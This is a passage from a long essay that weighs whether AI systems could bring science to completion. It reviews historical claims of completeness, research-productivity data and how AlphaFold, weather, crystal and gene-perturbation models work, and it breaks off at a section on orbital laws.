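None of them thought that anyone had worked out all the consequences. Hawking told Newsweek in 1988 that there would still be lots to do after a theory of everything, but that it would be "like mountaineering after Everest", which is closer to a claim that only minor discoveries would remain.

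It is easy to slip from one meaning of completeness to another. Schmidt and Mahesh quote Michelson as writing that the "facts of physical science have all been discovered", but they leave out the words just before, "more important fundamental laws and". Michelson was talking mainly about laws, but the shortened quotation makes him seem to say that nobody will ever discover another fact, which is absurd and not what he believed.

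### What remains after the laws

Dirac was right about chemistry, which makes his claim a good test of how much the laws settle. Horgan set out in 2020 to learn the mathematics of quantum mechanics, and the lack of exact solutions beyond hydrogen made him more sceptical that physicists could ever describe everything mathematically. But for small atoms, approximations can be precise enough. Physicists have calculated the energy of an idealised helium atom, which has two electrons, to more than thirty digits. The main difficulty is that the work grows so quickly as particles are added. An electron's spin can point up or down, and a full description of the spins of n electrons needs 2ⁿ numbers. Ten electrons need 1,024 numbers, and three hundred need about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

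Physicists therefore have to find shortcuts, and finding one can be a major discovery. In 1982 experimenters cooled a thin layer of electrons in a strong magnetic field and found that its Hall conductance settled at one third of a fixed unit, when theory seemed to allow only whole multiples. Nobody had predicted this from the relevant equations, which were more than fifty years old. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) describes how Robert Laughlin explained the result the following year. A direct calculation was beyond any computer, so Laughlin, who later won a Nobel Prize for this work, guessed the form of the answer from its symmetry and from how it had to behave in extreme cases.

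Biology has a further gap, because the laws of physics allow many things that never happened. Nearly all living things use the same code to translate genes into proteins, but biologists have altered the code in bacteria and the bacteria survived. Someone who knew only the laws of physics could not say which code life on Earth uses. In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, the astrophysicist Frank (2026) argues more broadly that nobody can derive mountains, planets, life or societies from axioms, and that scientists have to know such things exist before they can try to explain them. This is a good objection to the hope of deducing biology from physics. It is weaker against an AI system that has read the biological literature or can order an experiment, because that system doesn't have to start from axioms either.

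In *Theories of Everything* (1995), the philosopher of physics Michael Redhead discusses a more modest idea of completeness, that experimental science might end as the mapping of the globe did. Explorers finished that map in less than 500 years. There are infinitely many exact locations on Earth, but the map is complete on any "interesting" scale, and only detail is left.

But people have to decide which details are interesting before they know what those details contain. By 1900 geographers had drawn nearly all the world's coastlines, and mapping the sea floor must have seemed like a matter of filling in depths. In the 1950s Marie Tharp plotted those depths for the Atlantic and found a long rift valley down the middle. Her map helped persuade geologists that the continents move. A claim that only minor discoveries remain is therefore harder to support than a claim to know certain laws, because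 it requires some knowledge of discoveries nobody has made.

### The argument from past failures

Schmidt and Mahesh use the old predictions as a warning without spelling out how the warning works. Written out, the argument would go like this:

- Eminent scientists confidently announced that their science was nearly complete.
- They turned out to be wrong.
- People now say something similar about AI.
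- So nobody should believe them.

Richard Panek goes further in Nautilus' *The Comforting Certainty of Unanswered Questions*. He says he is sure that science "never will near" its end, which makes him as certain about its future as anyone he quotes. He adds to the usual examples the British scientist William Dampier, who remembered Cambridge in the 1890s as a place where little seemed to remain except measuring constants to another decimal place. J. J. Thomson, who discovered the electron, remembered much the same. Both were there, so their memories are some evidence that the belief was common in Cambridge. But Panek also describes Kelvin as declaring the sky clear apart from two clouds, one of them black-body radiation. Kelvin neither called the sky otherwise clear nor named black-body radiation as one of the clouds.

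The record contains fewer confident predictions that science is complete than the popular list suggests. Without Maxwell, Kelvin and Hawking, the list includes only Michelson, Jolly, Born and Dirac, and Dirac was largely right.

The failed predictions are also a biased sample, because a physicist wrongly declaring the subject finished makes a better story than a scientist correctly saying that a list is complete. In 1913 Henry Moseley used X-rays to give each chemical element a whole number. The gaps in these numbers showed that exactly seven elements were missing between hydrogen and uranium. Chemists and physicists had found all seven by 1945, and nobody has found an eighth. Moseley's work correctly showed that a fundamental list in chemistry would be complete, but essays about the end of science rarely mention it.

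With so few cases, adding one or two makes a large difference. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate the chance that the next claim will fail:

(failures + 1) / (cases + 2)

Michelson, Jolly and Born give three failures in three cases, so the chance of failure is 4/5. If Dirac counts as a success, the chance falls to 4/6, and if Moseley does too, it falls to 4/7, just over one half. Even these figures overstate the case for the argument, because the rule treats the cases as independent. Jolly and Michelson were wrong about the same physics, and the same two theories proved them wrong.

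A longer list of failed predictions would not settle the matter either. Even if physicists one day find all the fundamental laws, every earlier announcement that they had done so will have been wrong. We should expect a run of failures whether or not the search has an end, so Panek can't infer from the failures that it has none.

When Michelson made his prediction, physicists already knew that they couldn't explain Mercury's orbit or the heat capacity of gases, and both turned out to need new laws. Nobody had yet measured what happens inside an atom. A reasonable way to test a claim that all the laws are known is therefore to ask what those laws fail to explain and what nobody has yet measured. Physics today would fail this test, because galaxies rotate as if they contained far more matter than astronomers can see, and physicists have no confirmed theory that covers both gravity and quantum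 mechanics.

### Horgan's case for limits

Horgan agreed that physicists would not find a final theory, but he did not think this left an endless supply of great discoveries. In *The End of Science* (1996) he argued that the search would stall because, as he retold it in November 2025, nobody could test the theories. String theory describes events at about 10⁻³⁵ metres, far too small for any conceivable experiment. When he pressed Edward Witten on this in 1991, Witten replied that "good wrong ideas are extremely scarce" and that none had ever come close to string theory's majesty. Horgan took him to mean that the theory was too beautiful to be wrong.

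He expected scientists who kept working on such questions to produce what he called "ironic" science, which is speculative and untestable, like literary criticism. He thought the same would happen to research on why the universe exists, how life began and how matter produces consciousness. In other areas he expected diminishing returns, because discoveries like evolution and the structure of DNA can be made only once and later work would mostly add detail to them.

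Horgan's prediction belongs with the claims about answerable questions. He said that scientists would run out of important questions they could answer, not that they would know everything.

Physicists attacked the book. Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate who worked on magnets and superconductors, coined the word "Horganism" for unwarranted pessimism about science that may fulfil itself. That risk is plausible, since students and funders who believe a field is finished will go elsewhere, and its progress will slow even if there is more to discover. Anderson also had a deeper reason to disagree. He had argued in a 1972 article, *More Is Different*, that large collections of particles follow their own principles, which are as fundamental as those of particle physics. On that view, Horgan was describing the end of particle physics, which is only one branch of science.

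In 1998 two teams of astronomers gave the critics an example when they found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which almost nobody had expected. This was a major discovery about the universe as a whole, made with telescopes, so it counts against the idea that only detail was left. String theory, however, is no easier to test than before.

In 2002 Horgan bet the physicist Michio Kaku $1,000 that nobody would win a Nobel Prize for string theory or any other unified theory by 2020, and Horgan won. The bet was a sensible way to make a vague dispute precise, but eighteen years is not long for this kind of prize, so Kaku could easily have lost even if a unified theory was correct. Peter Higgs, for example, proposed his particle in 1964 and won in 2013, the year after experimenters announced that they had found it.

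Particle physics has since looked more like Horgan's forecast than his critics expected. The Large Hadron Collider, an accelerator near Geneva, found the Higgs boson in 2012 but no new physics beyond it, and Wolchover (2026), in *Is Particle Physics Dead, Dying, or Just Hard?*, describes a field that has been in crisis for more than a decade. Woit's blog post *Contemplating the End of Physics* responds to an article by Robbert Dijkgraaf, then director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Woit thought Dijkgraaf had more or less announced that Horgan's scenario had arrived for fundamental laws. Dijkgraaf was cheerful about it, because he saw endless physical systems that people could build from the known pieces. His optimism is compatible with a crisis in particle physics, because the search for laws may be stuck while the study of their consequences has barely started.

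By November 2025 Horgan had become more hopeful. He thought quantum computing, although "egregiously hyped", might revive the exchange between theory and experiment that drove physics in the early twentieth century. He still predicted that physics will never explain why we exist, but said he hoped he was wrong.

### Evidence that research is slowing

Economists have tried to measure diminishing returns directly. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues asked how much research it takes to maintain a steady rate of progress. In their best-known case, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They estimated that research productivity in the American economy as a whole halves about every 13 years.

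Total progress can still continue, as it did with chips, if the number of researchers grows fast enough. The figures also don't show why each researcher achieves less. There may be less left to find, or the remaining discoveries may need more reading, more calculation and larger teams than earlier ones. If the second explanation is right, a machine that reads and calculates cheaply could reverse the trend.

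Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk looked at science itself in a 2023 paper in *Nature*, using 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They wanted to know how often a new paper makes earlier work obsolete. Their measure, the CD index, looks at later papers that cite either the paper in question or the works in its reference list:

CD = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later papers that cite only the paper itself, b is the number that cite both it and its references, and c is the number that cite only its references. A score of 1 means that everyone cites the paper without citing its references, and a score of −1 means that everyone who cites it also cites its references. Between 1945 and 2010 the average score for papers fell by more than 90 per cent in every broad field.

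One weakness of the formula is that a paper with no references listed in the database scores a perfect 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because b and c are both zero. In 2024 Vincent Holst and colleagues reported that the data contained many such records, that most of the original papers did have references, and that these errors were more common in older records. They attributed the decline to the errors. Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that a significant decline remained after they excluded the faulty records. It would be unwise to rely heavily on the original figure of 90 per cent. This dispute does not affect Bloom's results, which do not use citations, but those results mostly concern technology and provide little evidence on whether physicists are running out of laws to discover.

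### What people now say about AI

Schmidt and Mahesh write that the end-of-science feeling "is in the air again", but the only statement they quote to show it is Google DeepMind's description of AlphaFold as a template, and that statement is about speed. Hassabis and colleagues went on to say that they were pursuing similar breakthroughs in fields from fusion to Earth sciences, which implies that much remains to be done. They did say that AlphaFold 2 "solved" protein structure prediction, which claims completeness for a single problem. Their statement that the drug company Isomorphic Labs has "an ambition to one day solve all diseases" covers much more, but it has no date.

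In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, is even further from announcing an end to science. He expects AI to be a tool for the next decade or so and human experts to keep supplying the hypotheses, though they may work ten or a hundred times more efficiently. The result would be "a new golden era of discovery". He prefers problems whose solutions open new branches of research. He does not share Michelson's view that physicists have already found most of what is fundamental, and he lists time and gravity among the things nobody understands.

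Other people have made claims that sound more like completion. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, imagined that high-energy physics might be solved one year and space colonisation might begin the next, according to a paraphrase in Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*. He was giving an example of how fast the 2030s might go, and he didn't say what solving high-energy physics would involve.

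The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis and the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross were more definite. They published a 92-page plan on 15 February 2026, according to Daily Friend's *The giddy side of AI* (2026). In his summary, The Innermost Loop's *Solve Everything*, Wissner-Gross predicts that "math, code, and physics become formal verification utilities" in 2026 and 2027, and that "chemistry, materials science, and biology capitulate" between 2028 and 2031.

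This claim gives a date for finishing several sciences, but it is mostly about the consequences of known laws. The plan counts a field as solved when its service is "as boring and reliable as tap water". A physicist would ask for the consequences of a theory and get them, which implies that experts would have much less to do. However, it is a mistake to group physics with mathematics and code, because a computer can't check whether a theory describes the world in the same way that it can check a proof against axioms or a program against a specification.

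The forecast already looks reasonable for calculation alone. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports a test that the theorist Suvrat Raju built from 50 unpublished results, each of which would take a leading physicist about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed to solve nearly 90 per cent. When Raju's team gave it the official answers to the rest, it found mistakes in them, and the corrected score was 49 out of 50. Correct answers cost less than $3 each on average. Raju said physicists had "kind of hit the ceiling of well-defined calculations that people can do", but added that open research is a different matter.

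The clearest recent goal concerning laws comes from FirstPrinciples, a non-profit organisation with a staff of 21. *Building the AI Physicist* sets a target of the end of 2035 for the organisation's system to develop a framework that "unifies (or transcends)" quantum mechanics and general relativity. FirstPrinciples chose the date partly to create urgency and does not present it as a forecast. The goal is close to what Hawking hoped for in 1980, but he wanted a theory with no adjustable numbers, and a framework could unify the two theories and still contain many.

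Producing a candidate theory may be easier than testing it. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists a candidate framework for quantising gravity among the results that AI systems helped produce in ten days that November. Horgan's objection applies to it as much as to string theory. The Large Hadron Collider reaches about 10¹³ electronvolts, and Hawking expected the structure of space and time to become detectable at about 10²⁸. Faster reasoning does not overcome that gap unless it leads someone to a test that works at lower energies.

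Some physicists expect AI to change their jobs. Chua's *Is 'vibe physics' the future?* (2026) reports that Matthew Schwartz of Harvard University showed a slide at a conference in Denver in March 2026 that read "AI will keep getting better and better at physics. We will not". Jared Kaplan, a physicist who co-founded Anthropic, has forecast that AI will replace theoretical physicists. 4gravitons' *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological* (2026) responds by imagining that Anthropic could already generate papers as good as Witten's. Witten is retired and draws no salary, so nobody could fire him, and he would probably keep writing. Whether physicists have work depends on who pays them and what for, as well as on what machines can do. It has little to do with how much is left to discover, since machines could take over a science that was far from complete.

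In *Will AI solve physics?* (Daniel and Kelly's Extraordinary Universe, 2026), the particle physicist Daniel Whiteson recalls hearing a man from Anthropic say on a conference panel that AI was going to "solve physics". Whiteson answered that this was nonsense, because he could not imagine a moment when people had no more questions about the universe. That is a good reply if the man meant that AI would answer every answerable question. But he may have meant only that it would find the fundamental laws, and people could know all of those and still be curious about everything else. Whiteson allows that AI might solve the current generation of problems. As with Born, the remark comes from someone else's account, so we can't check what the speaker meant.

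Most of these claims differ from the old ones in a way that matters to the argument from past failures. Jolly and Michelson thought that little of fundamental importance was left to find, whereas Altman and Wissner-Gross think that a great deal is left and that machines will deal with it quickly. Earlier forecasts about machines are a fairer comparison. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. They were right about what computers would do, but wrong by decades about when. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, and the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, remained unsolved until November 2026.

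## What AlphaFold needed, and how far other fields can copy it

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty standard kinds. Biologists write the chain as a string of letters, one for each amino acid. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does, but finding that shape by experiment can take years. A computer can't try every possible shape, since Cyrus Levinthal estimated in 1969 that a typical chain could fold in about 10³⁰⁰ ways.

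### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a structure

Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) explain in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that AlphaFold 2 first searches databases of protein sequences for relatives of the target protein, such as the same protein in other species. It then lines them up in a table called a multiple sequence alignment, with one row per sequence and one column per position in the chain.

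The alignment contains clues about the protein's shape. Suppose the amino acid at position 40 has a positive charge and touches a negatively charged one at position 112. A mutation that reverses the first charge tends to damage the protein unless another mutation reverses the second, so most species have both changes or neither. If two columns of the alignment change together, the two positions probably touch, even if far apart along the chain. *Starting at Go* describes this as the idea behind the statistical methods researchers turned to around 2010.

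A neural network then works on two tables at once. One is the alignment. The other has an entry for every pair of positions (90,000 entries for a chain of 300) and stores what the network has worked out about how the two are placed. Information passes back and forth between the tables through 48 blocks of calculation. Part of each block deals with triangles, because the distances between any three positions i, j and k must satisfy

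d(i, k) ≤ d(i, j) + d(j, k)

If i is 5 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre) from j, and j is 6 Å from k, then i and k can't be more than 11 Å apart. The network revises each side of a triangle using the other two, which makes consistent distances easier to learn but doesn't guarantee them.

The last stage builds the protein's shape, treating each amino acid as a separate rigid piece. All the pieces start at the same point, facing the same way. The network moves and rotates them into position and adds the side groups. It then feeds the result back in, making four passes in all. Some proteins take shape within the network's first few blocks, but with ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19, the network kept rearranging the pieces almost to the end. The network also gives a confidence score for each amino acid.

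The test was CASP14, the 2020 round of a contest that takes place every two years. The organisers choose proteins whose structures experimenters have recently solved but not published, or are still solving. Teams see only the sequences and, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, have three weeks to return their predictions. One measure of error is

error = √[(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n]

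where each d is the distance between the predicted and measured positions of one backbone atom, after laying one structure over the other and leaving out the worst 5 per cent of atoms. AlphaFold's median error was 0.96 Å, and the next best entry's was 2.8 Å. A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. Jumper and colleagues also tried 3,144 chains that had entered the Protein Data Bank after AlphaFold's training data ended and that had no close relative in those data. The median error was 1.46 Å, so the success was not peculiar to the contest.

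### What it learned and what its designers built in

Many patterns fit any finite set of examples equally well. A learning system's *inductive bias* is the set of assumptions that lead it to some of these patterns rather than others. AlphaFold's designers chose theirs for proteins. They gave the network alignments as input, made it compare distances in triangles, and ensured that rotating the whole protein would not change the answer. In its slides for the contest, DeepMind (2020) described physical insights as "built into the network structure, not just a process around it".

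The network learned the rest from examples. Its designers gave it no formula for hydrogen bonds, which help hold a folded protein together, but it forms them correctly. They also left out a constraint that a chemist might have insisted on, that the chain stay connected while its pieces move. With that constraint, moving one piece would drag others along. A conventional physics program corrects the links at the end, which makes the structure more realistic but no more accurate. AlphaFold therefore gives some support both to Gomes, who wants to build knowledge into models, and to Albergotti, who thinks that experts' knowledge gets in the way.

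The design greatly reduced the number of structures that AlphaFold needed. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFold*, rebuilt AlphaFold 2 and trained it on random samples of its data. They scored the predictions from 0 to 1 according to how well the distances between nearby atoms matched the real ones:

| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Full set, about 132,000 structures | 0.83 |
| 10,000 chains | Above 0.81 |
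| 1,000 chains | 0.64 |
| First AlphaFold (2018), over 100,000 chains | 0.62 |

The new design scored slightly higher when trained on 1,000 chains than the old one did with a hundred times as many, though the comparison is approximate because the old design's 2018 score comes from a different set of proteins. The small training runs were also short, and models trained so briefly do not learn the less common structural elements.

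These runs reduced only the number of structures, but AlphaFold also depends on sequences. Its accuracy drops substantially when the alignment contains fewer than about 30 related sequences, and one of the databases it searches covers 2.2 billion. So AlphaFold needed fewer measured structures than people tend to assume, but it also needed an enormous set of sequences, which existed because reading genes had become cheap. A field that wants to copy it may also need an equivalent second dataset.

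### The figures of 53 years and $21 billion

*AI for science needs reasoning, not just data* gives three figures for the Protein Data Bank: 170,000 structures, 53 years and, "by a recent estimate", $21 billion worth of experiments. The first matches DeepMind's November 2020 announcement, in which Hassabis and colleagues gave about 170,000 as the size of both the archive and the training set. The other two probably come from *Protein Data Bank (PDB)*, a 2025 review by Berman and Burley, two of the archive's leaders. Its subtitle includes "Fifty-three years young".

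The figures describe the archive at different dates. It opened in 1971 and was 53 years old in 2024, but the published AlphaFold 2 was trained on structures from April 2018 or earlier, when the archive was 47 years old. The $21 billion is the estimated cost of replacing the 214,070 structures the archive held in 2023. RCSB PDB's *Impact*, a page from the American centre that helps run the archive, explains that the estimate assumes $100,000 per structure. At that price, the roughly 132,000 structures in AlphaFold's training set would cost $13 billion. The 10,000 chains that nearly matched the full set early in training would cost at most $1 billion.

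Even $1 billion is far more than most fields could raise for a dataset, so the correction doesn't overturn the argument. But biologists worked out each structure to answer some question of their own, and the archive collected the results, so nobody had to raise $21 billion to train a model. Berman and Burley estimate that adding a structure to the archive cost about $420 in 2023, less than 1 per cent of the cost of even an inexpensive experiment. Getting people to share their data was slower. Depositing data was voluntary until crystallographers published guidelines in 1989, after which most journals began to require it. The archive has required the underlying X-ray measurements only since 2008.

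These rules helped to make the data consistent. AlphaFold also had a clear target, since most sequences fold into one main shape, and CASP had been testing predictions blind since 1994. The method does worse when the target is less clear, as with proteins that switch between two quite different folds. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* describes how Patrick Bryant and Frank Noé retrained AlphaFold 2 on data that excluded alternative shapes. The retrained model predicted 57 per cent of the missing shapes, mostly ones that involved small or moderate changes, and systematically failed on proteins that switch folds.

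### Weather

Weather forecasting meets all these conditions. Forecasters know what they want to predict, and the weather that follows provides a blind test of every forecast. The data come from ERA5, a global record that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes by fitting a physics-based model of the atmosphere to past observations. The model keeps the record complete and consistent even where nobody took a measurement, so most data-driven forecasting systems train on data that come partly from known physics.

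One of the first successes was Huawei's Pangu-Weather, which was trained on 39 years of ERA5 data. According to *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks* (2023), its errors in a standard five-day pressure forecast were 11 per cent smaller than those of ECMWF's operational model, and it ran more than 10,000 times faster.

Such models might fail on storms stronger than any in the record. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by training five versions of a model called FourCastNet. One version was trained on data without any cyclones of Category 3 or above, and others on data that lacked them only in a single ocean basin. They then tested the models on 20 storms of Category 5, the highest category. The version trained without any strong cyclones could not forecast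 the Category 5 storms, but the versions trained on strong cyclones in one basin showed skill in the other.

The storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024 allowed a similar test. About 60 millimetres of rain fell in twelve hours, averaged over a square 100 kilometres wide, while the highest such figure for the area in the training data was 33. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that two of three AI models predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. The third got the timing right but predicted less than 33 millimetres. The models had probably learned from storms of the same type elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, which had brought as much rain or more. The evidence is less direct than for the cyclones, because retraining these larger models without the foreign storms would have cost too much. ECMWF's physics-based model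 also forecast the event well.

AI models have since overtaken physics-based ones at predicting where cyclones go. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, August 2026) presented Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones. Its average error in a storm's position five days ahead was 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for ECMWF's set of physics-based forecasts. It also predicted wind speed, previously a weak point for AI, better than a specialised American hurricane model. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested a related Google model called FGN. It predicted the positions of 90 per cent of 41 storms in 2025 more accurately than ECMWF's forecasts did, but still underestimated the strongest winds.

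A small amount of extra data seems to account for much of this difference. ERA5 makes cyclones too weak, partly because its grid is too coarse to resolve the strongest winds, and models trained on it make the same error. WeatherNext Cyclones was trained on about 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and a 10-megabyte file that experts had compiled on nearly 5,000 real cyclones. The file was about one two-millionth of the total, but it contained the wind speeds that the larger dataset got wrong.

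Results on record heat are also encouraging. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports that AI models missed far fewer records than ECMWF's forecasts, contrary to an earlier study. This may not conflict with the cyclone experiment, since a temperature that breaks the record in one place may have occurred in another. Forecasting a storm stronger than any on Earth since 1979 would be a harder test.

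### Crystals

In materials science, Google DeepMind's GNoME had a target that a computer could calculate. A crystal is stable if its atoms could not lower their energy by rearranging themselves into other compounds:

ΔE = E(crystal) − E(best mixture of competing compounds)

If ΔE is zero or less, the crystal should not break down, at least at absolute zero. Quantum-mechanical calculations approximate these energies well but are slow. GNoME started from about 48,000 known stable crystals. Kohli recounts that 28,000 of them came from earlier computation. Its network estimated the energies of new candidates, a quantum calculation checked the promising ones, and the results went back into the training data. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant et al., 2023) reported that the share of candidates that passed the check rose from under 6 per cent to over 80 per cent.

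GNoME predicted 2.2 million crystals and rated about 380,000 of them as the most stable. Kohli calls this the equivalent of 800 years of progress, a comparison that counts each predicted crystal as if a chemist had discovered it. Merchant and colleagues reported that other laboratories had already made 736 of the crystals independently, so some predictions were certainly right.

Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials scientists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, reviewed the proposals in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024) and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many of the proposals were minor variations on known compounds, and more than 18,000 contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, which makes practical use unlikely. Cheetham and Seshadri also objected to the word "materials" for compounds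 that had no demonstrated use.

The criticism shows that a low energy is a poor substitute for what materials scientists want, which is a substance that someone can make and use. It does not show that GNoME calculated the energies badly. In protein folding, AlphaFold predicted the quantity that biologists wanted.

Similarly, crystals made from AI predictions may not be new. In 2023 researchers reported that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Josh Leeman and colleagues re-examined the results in 2024 and concluded that none was new. The predictions gave each element its own fixed positions in the crystal, but atoms of similar elements often swap places at random, so many of the supposedly new compounds were probably known, disordered ones. Microsoft's MatterGen, which designs crystals with requested properties, faced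 the same objection in 2025. Its one synthesised example, an oxide of tantalum and chromium, matched a disordered compound that chemists had described in 1972.

### Gene perturbation

Biologists can raise or lower the activity of a chosen gene and measure how thousands of other genes respond. Predicting these responses well would save a lot of experiments, since 20,000 human genes make about 200 million pairs to test. Several groups have trained foundation models on data from tens of millions of cells to make these predictions.

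Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders compared seven deep-learning models, five of them foundation models, with very simple rivals. Their paper, published in *Nature Methods* in 2025, has the title *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. They used an experiment that had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. One rival just added the effects of the single genes on a logarithmic scale:

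change(A and B) = change(A) + change(B)

If raising gene A's activity doubles the activity of gene C, and raising gene B's activity quadruples it, this rule predicts an eightfold increase when both are raised together. Every deep-learning model had larger errors than this rule, even though the rule used no data on pairs.

Adding the separate effects of two genes can never predict the cases that interest biologists most, in which the combined effect differs from that sum. But the deep-learning models were no better at finding these cases than a baseline that always predicted no change. Nor were they consistently more accurate than the average response to altering the other genes when predicting the effect of a gene that had not been altered in the training data.

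A shortage of cells can't fully explain this. Biologists had observed most of the cells in the large collections without altering any gene. Ahlmann-Eltze and his colleagues found that data from such collections barely helped a simple linear model, whereas data from other perturbation experiments helped it noticeably. The models apparently had too little data from perturbation experiments.

The scoring may also have been unfair to the deep-learning models. Henry Miller and colleagues argued later in 2025 that common measures of error favour guesses close to the average, and that deep-learning models beat simple methods on better-calibrated measures. Structural biologists settled most of their arguments about scoring over many rounds of CASP. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, started a similar annual contest, the Virtual Cell Challenge, which tests models on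 unpublished perturbation data.

### Whether the missing data can be made

One reply to Schmidt and Mahesh is that researchers can generate the missing data deliberately, which should be faster than waiting decades for an archive to grow.

Simulation is the quickest way to produce data where scientists know the laws and have enough computing power. In 2025 Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory released Open Molecules 2025, a set of more than 100 million quantum calculations that took about six billion hours of processor time. Simulation might also supply the missing storms. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a weather model to simulate Hurricane Fiona, which had moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They made small changes to its starting conditions until the simulated storm turned west towards the American coast. It followed a path like Hurricane Sandy's in 2012,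 with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. They produced similar results from four other hurricanes and suggest using such storms as training data. But any mistakes in the weather model would carry over to the storms and to any model trained on them.

AlphaFold learned partly from artificial data. Its designers used an early version to predict structures for about 356,000 sequences, then trained the final version on a mix of three quarters predicted structures and one quarter real ones. This improved its accuracy considerably. It worked because the early version was already good and its confidence estimates showed which parts of its predictions were reliable, so a field with only a poor model could not start this way.

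Researchers who can't simulate a system have to get their data from experiments. In 2025 Tahoe Therapeutics, a California company, released measurements of 100 million cells, covering 50 kinds of cancer cell and about 1,100 drugs. It grew the kinds together, so each drug reached all of them under the same conditions. This removes some of the variation between experiments that Schmidt and Mahesh regard as the main obstacle, though cells in another laboratory may still behave differently. In January 2026 Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, announced a project with three drug companies to record how a billion cells respond to changes in their genes.

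Public programmes have the longest record of collecting data. Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome, published in *Nature* in January 2026, predicts how changes in DNA affect the activity of genes. It was trained on measurements that large public projects such as ENCODE had collected over two decades, and it matched or beat the best specialised models in 25 of 26 tests. In Britain, the OpenBind consortium set out in 2025 to collect 500,000 measurements of how drug-like molecules attach to proteins, about twenty times as many as scientists had gathered in the previous fifty years. It expects to take five years, so at least one field may not have to wait decades. But OpenBind uses X-ray crystallography, the technique that made the Protein Data Bank so consistent, and most fields have nothing as dependable.

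### What happens to topics without data

If AI works best where data are plentiful, researchers who use it may crowd into those areas. Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu and colleagues looked for this effect in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026). They used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers relied on AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects 1.4 years earlier.

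Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by placing similar papers close together on a mathematical map and comparing how widely the two groups spread. The AI papers covered a range 4.6 per cent narrower. Researchers who built on the same AI paper also interacted with one another 22 per cent less. Hao and colleagues think AI draws people towards established questions with plenty of data and away from those with little.

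The figures for individuals are hard to interpret, because ambitious or well-funded scientists may be quicker to adopt AI and would have published more anyway. The narrowing is small, but better scientists choosing AI would explain it only if they also preferred a narrower range of subjects. The narrowing could also reinforce itself, since a topic that few people study will produce little data for the next model. Most of the papers appeared before research agents were in use, so they are weak evidence of whether agents, which can work with scattered evidence, would widen the range again.

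## Whether accurate prediction shows that a model has found the law

AlphaFold and the best weather models are known for predicting accurately, but accurate prediction does not show that they have found the laws behind their data, as the example of planetary orbits illustrates.

### Mars around a heavier star

In 1619 Johannes Kepler published a rule that links the size of a planet's orbit to the time the planet takes to go round it:

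T² = a³

Here T is the time in years and a is half the longest diameter of the orbit, in astronomical units (AU, the average distance from the Earth to the Sun). For Mars, a is 1.524 and T is 1.881, so both sides come to about 3.54. The other planets fit about as well.

Newton's theory of gravity leads to a more general formula. If M is the mass of the star, measured in Suns, and the planet is much lighter than the star, then

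T² = a³ / M

All our planets orbit the same star, for which M is 1, so the two formulas give the same answers. If Mars had the same orbit around a star with twice the Sun's mass, Kepler's formula would still give a period of 1.881 years, but Newton's would give 1.881/√2, or 1.330 years.

Observing a moon would help distinguish the formulas, but recording more of the Sun's planets would not, because M would be 1 for all of them. Jupiter's moon Io orbits at 0.00282 AU. Kepler's formula for the planets gives it an orbital period of about 1.3 hours, but the actual period is about 42 hours. Newton's formula gives the right period if Jupiter has about 1/1,047 of the Sun's mass, and the same mass gives the right periods for Jupiter's other large moons.

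A failure to find a law may therefore result from the data rather than the method. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) describes a test that separates these causes by keeping one law fixed and changing only how an AI system may observe it, so that the law can be identified from the data in only one of the two versions. According to the paper, earlier systems such as Google's Co-Scientist do not check whether they have stalled because their ideas are weak or because the answer is missing from the data.

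### A transformer trained on orbits

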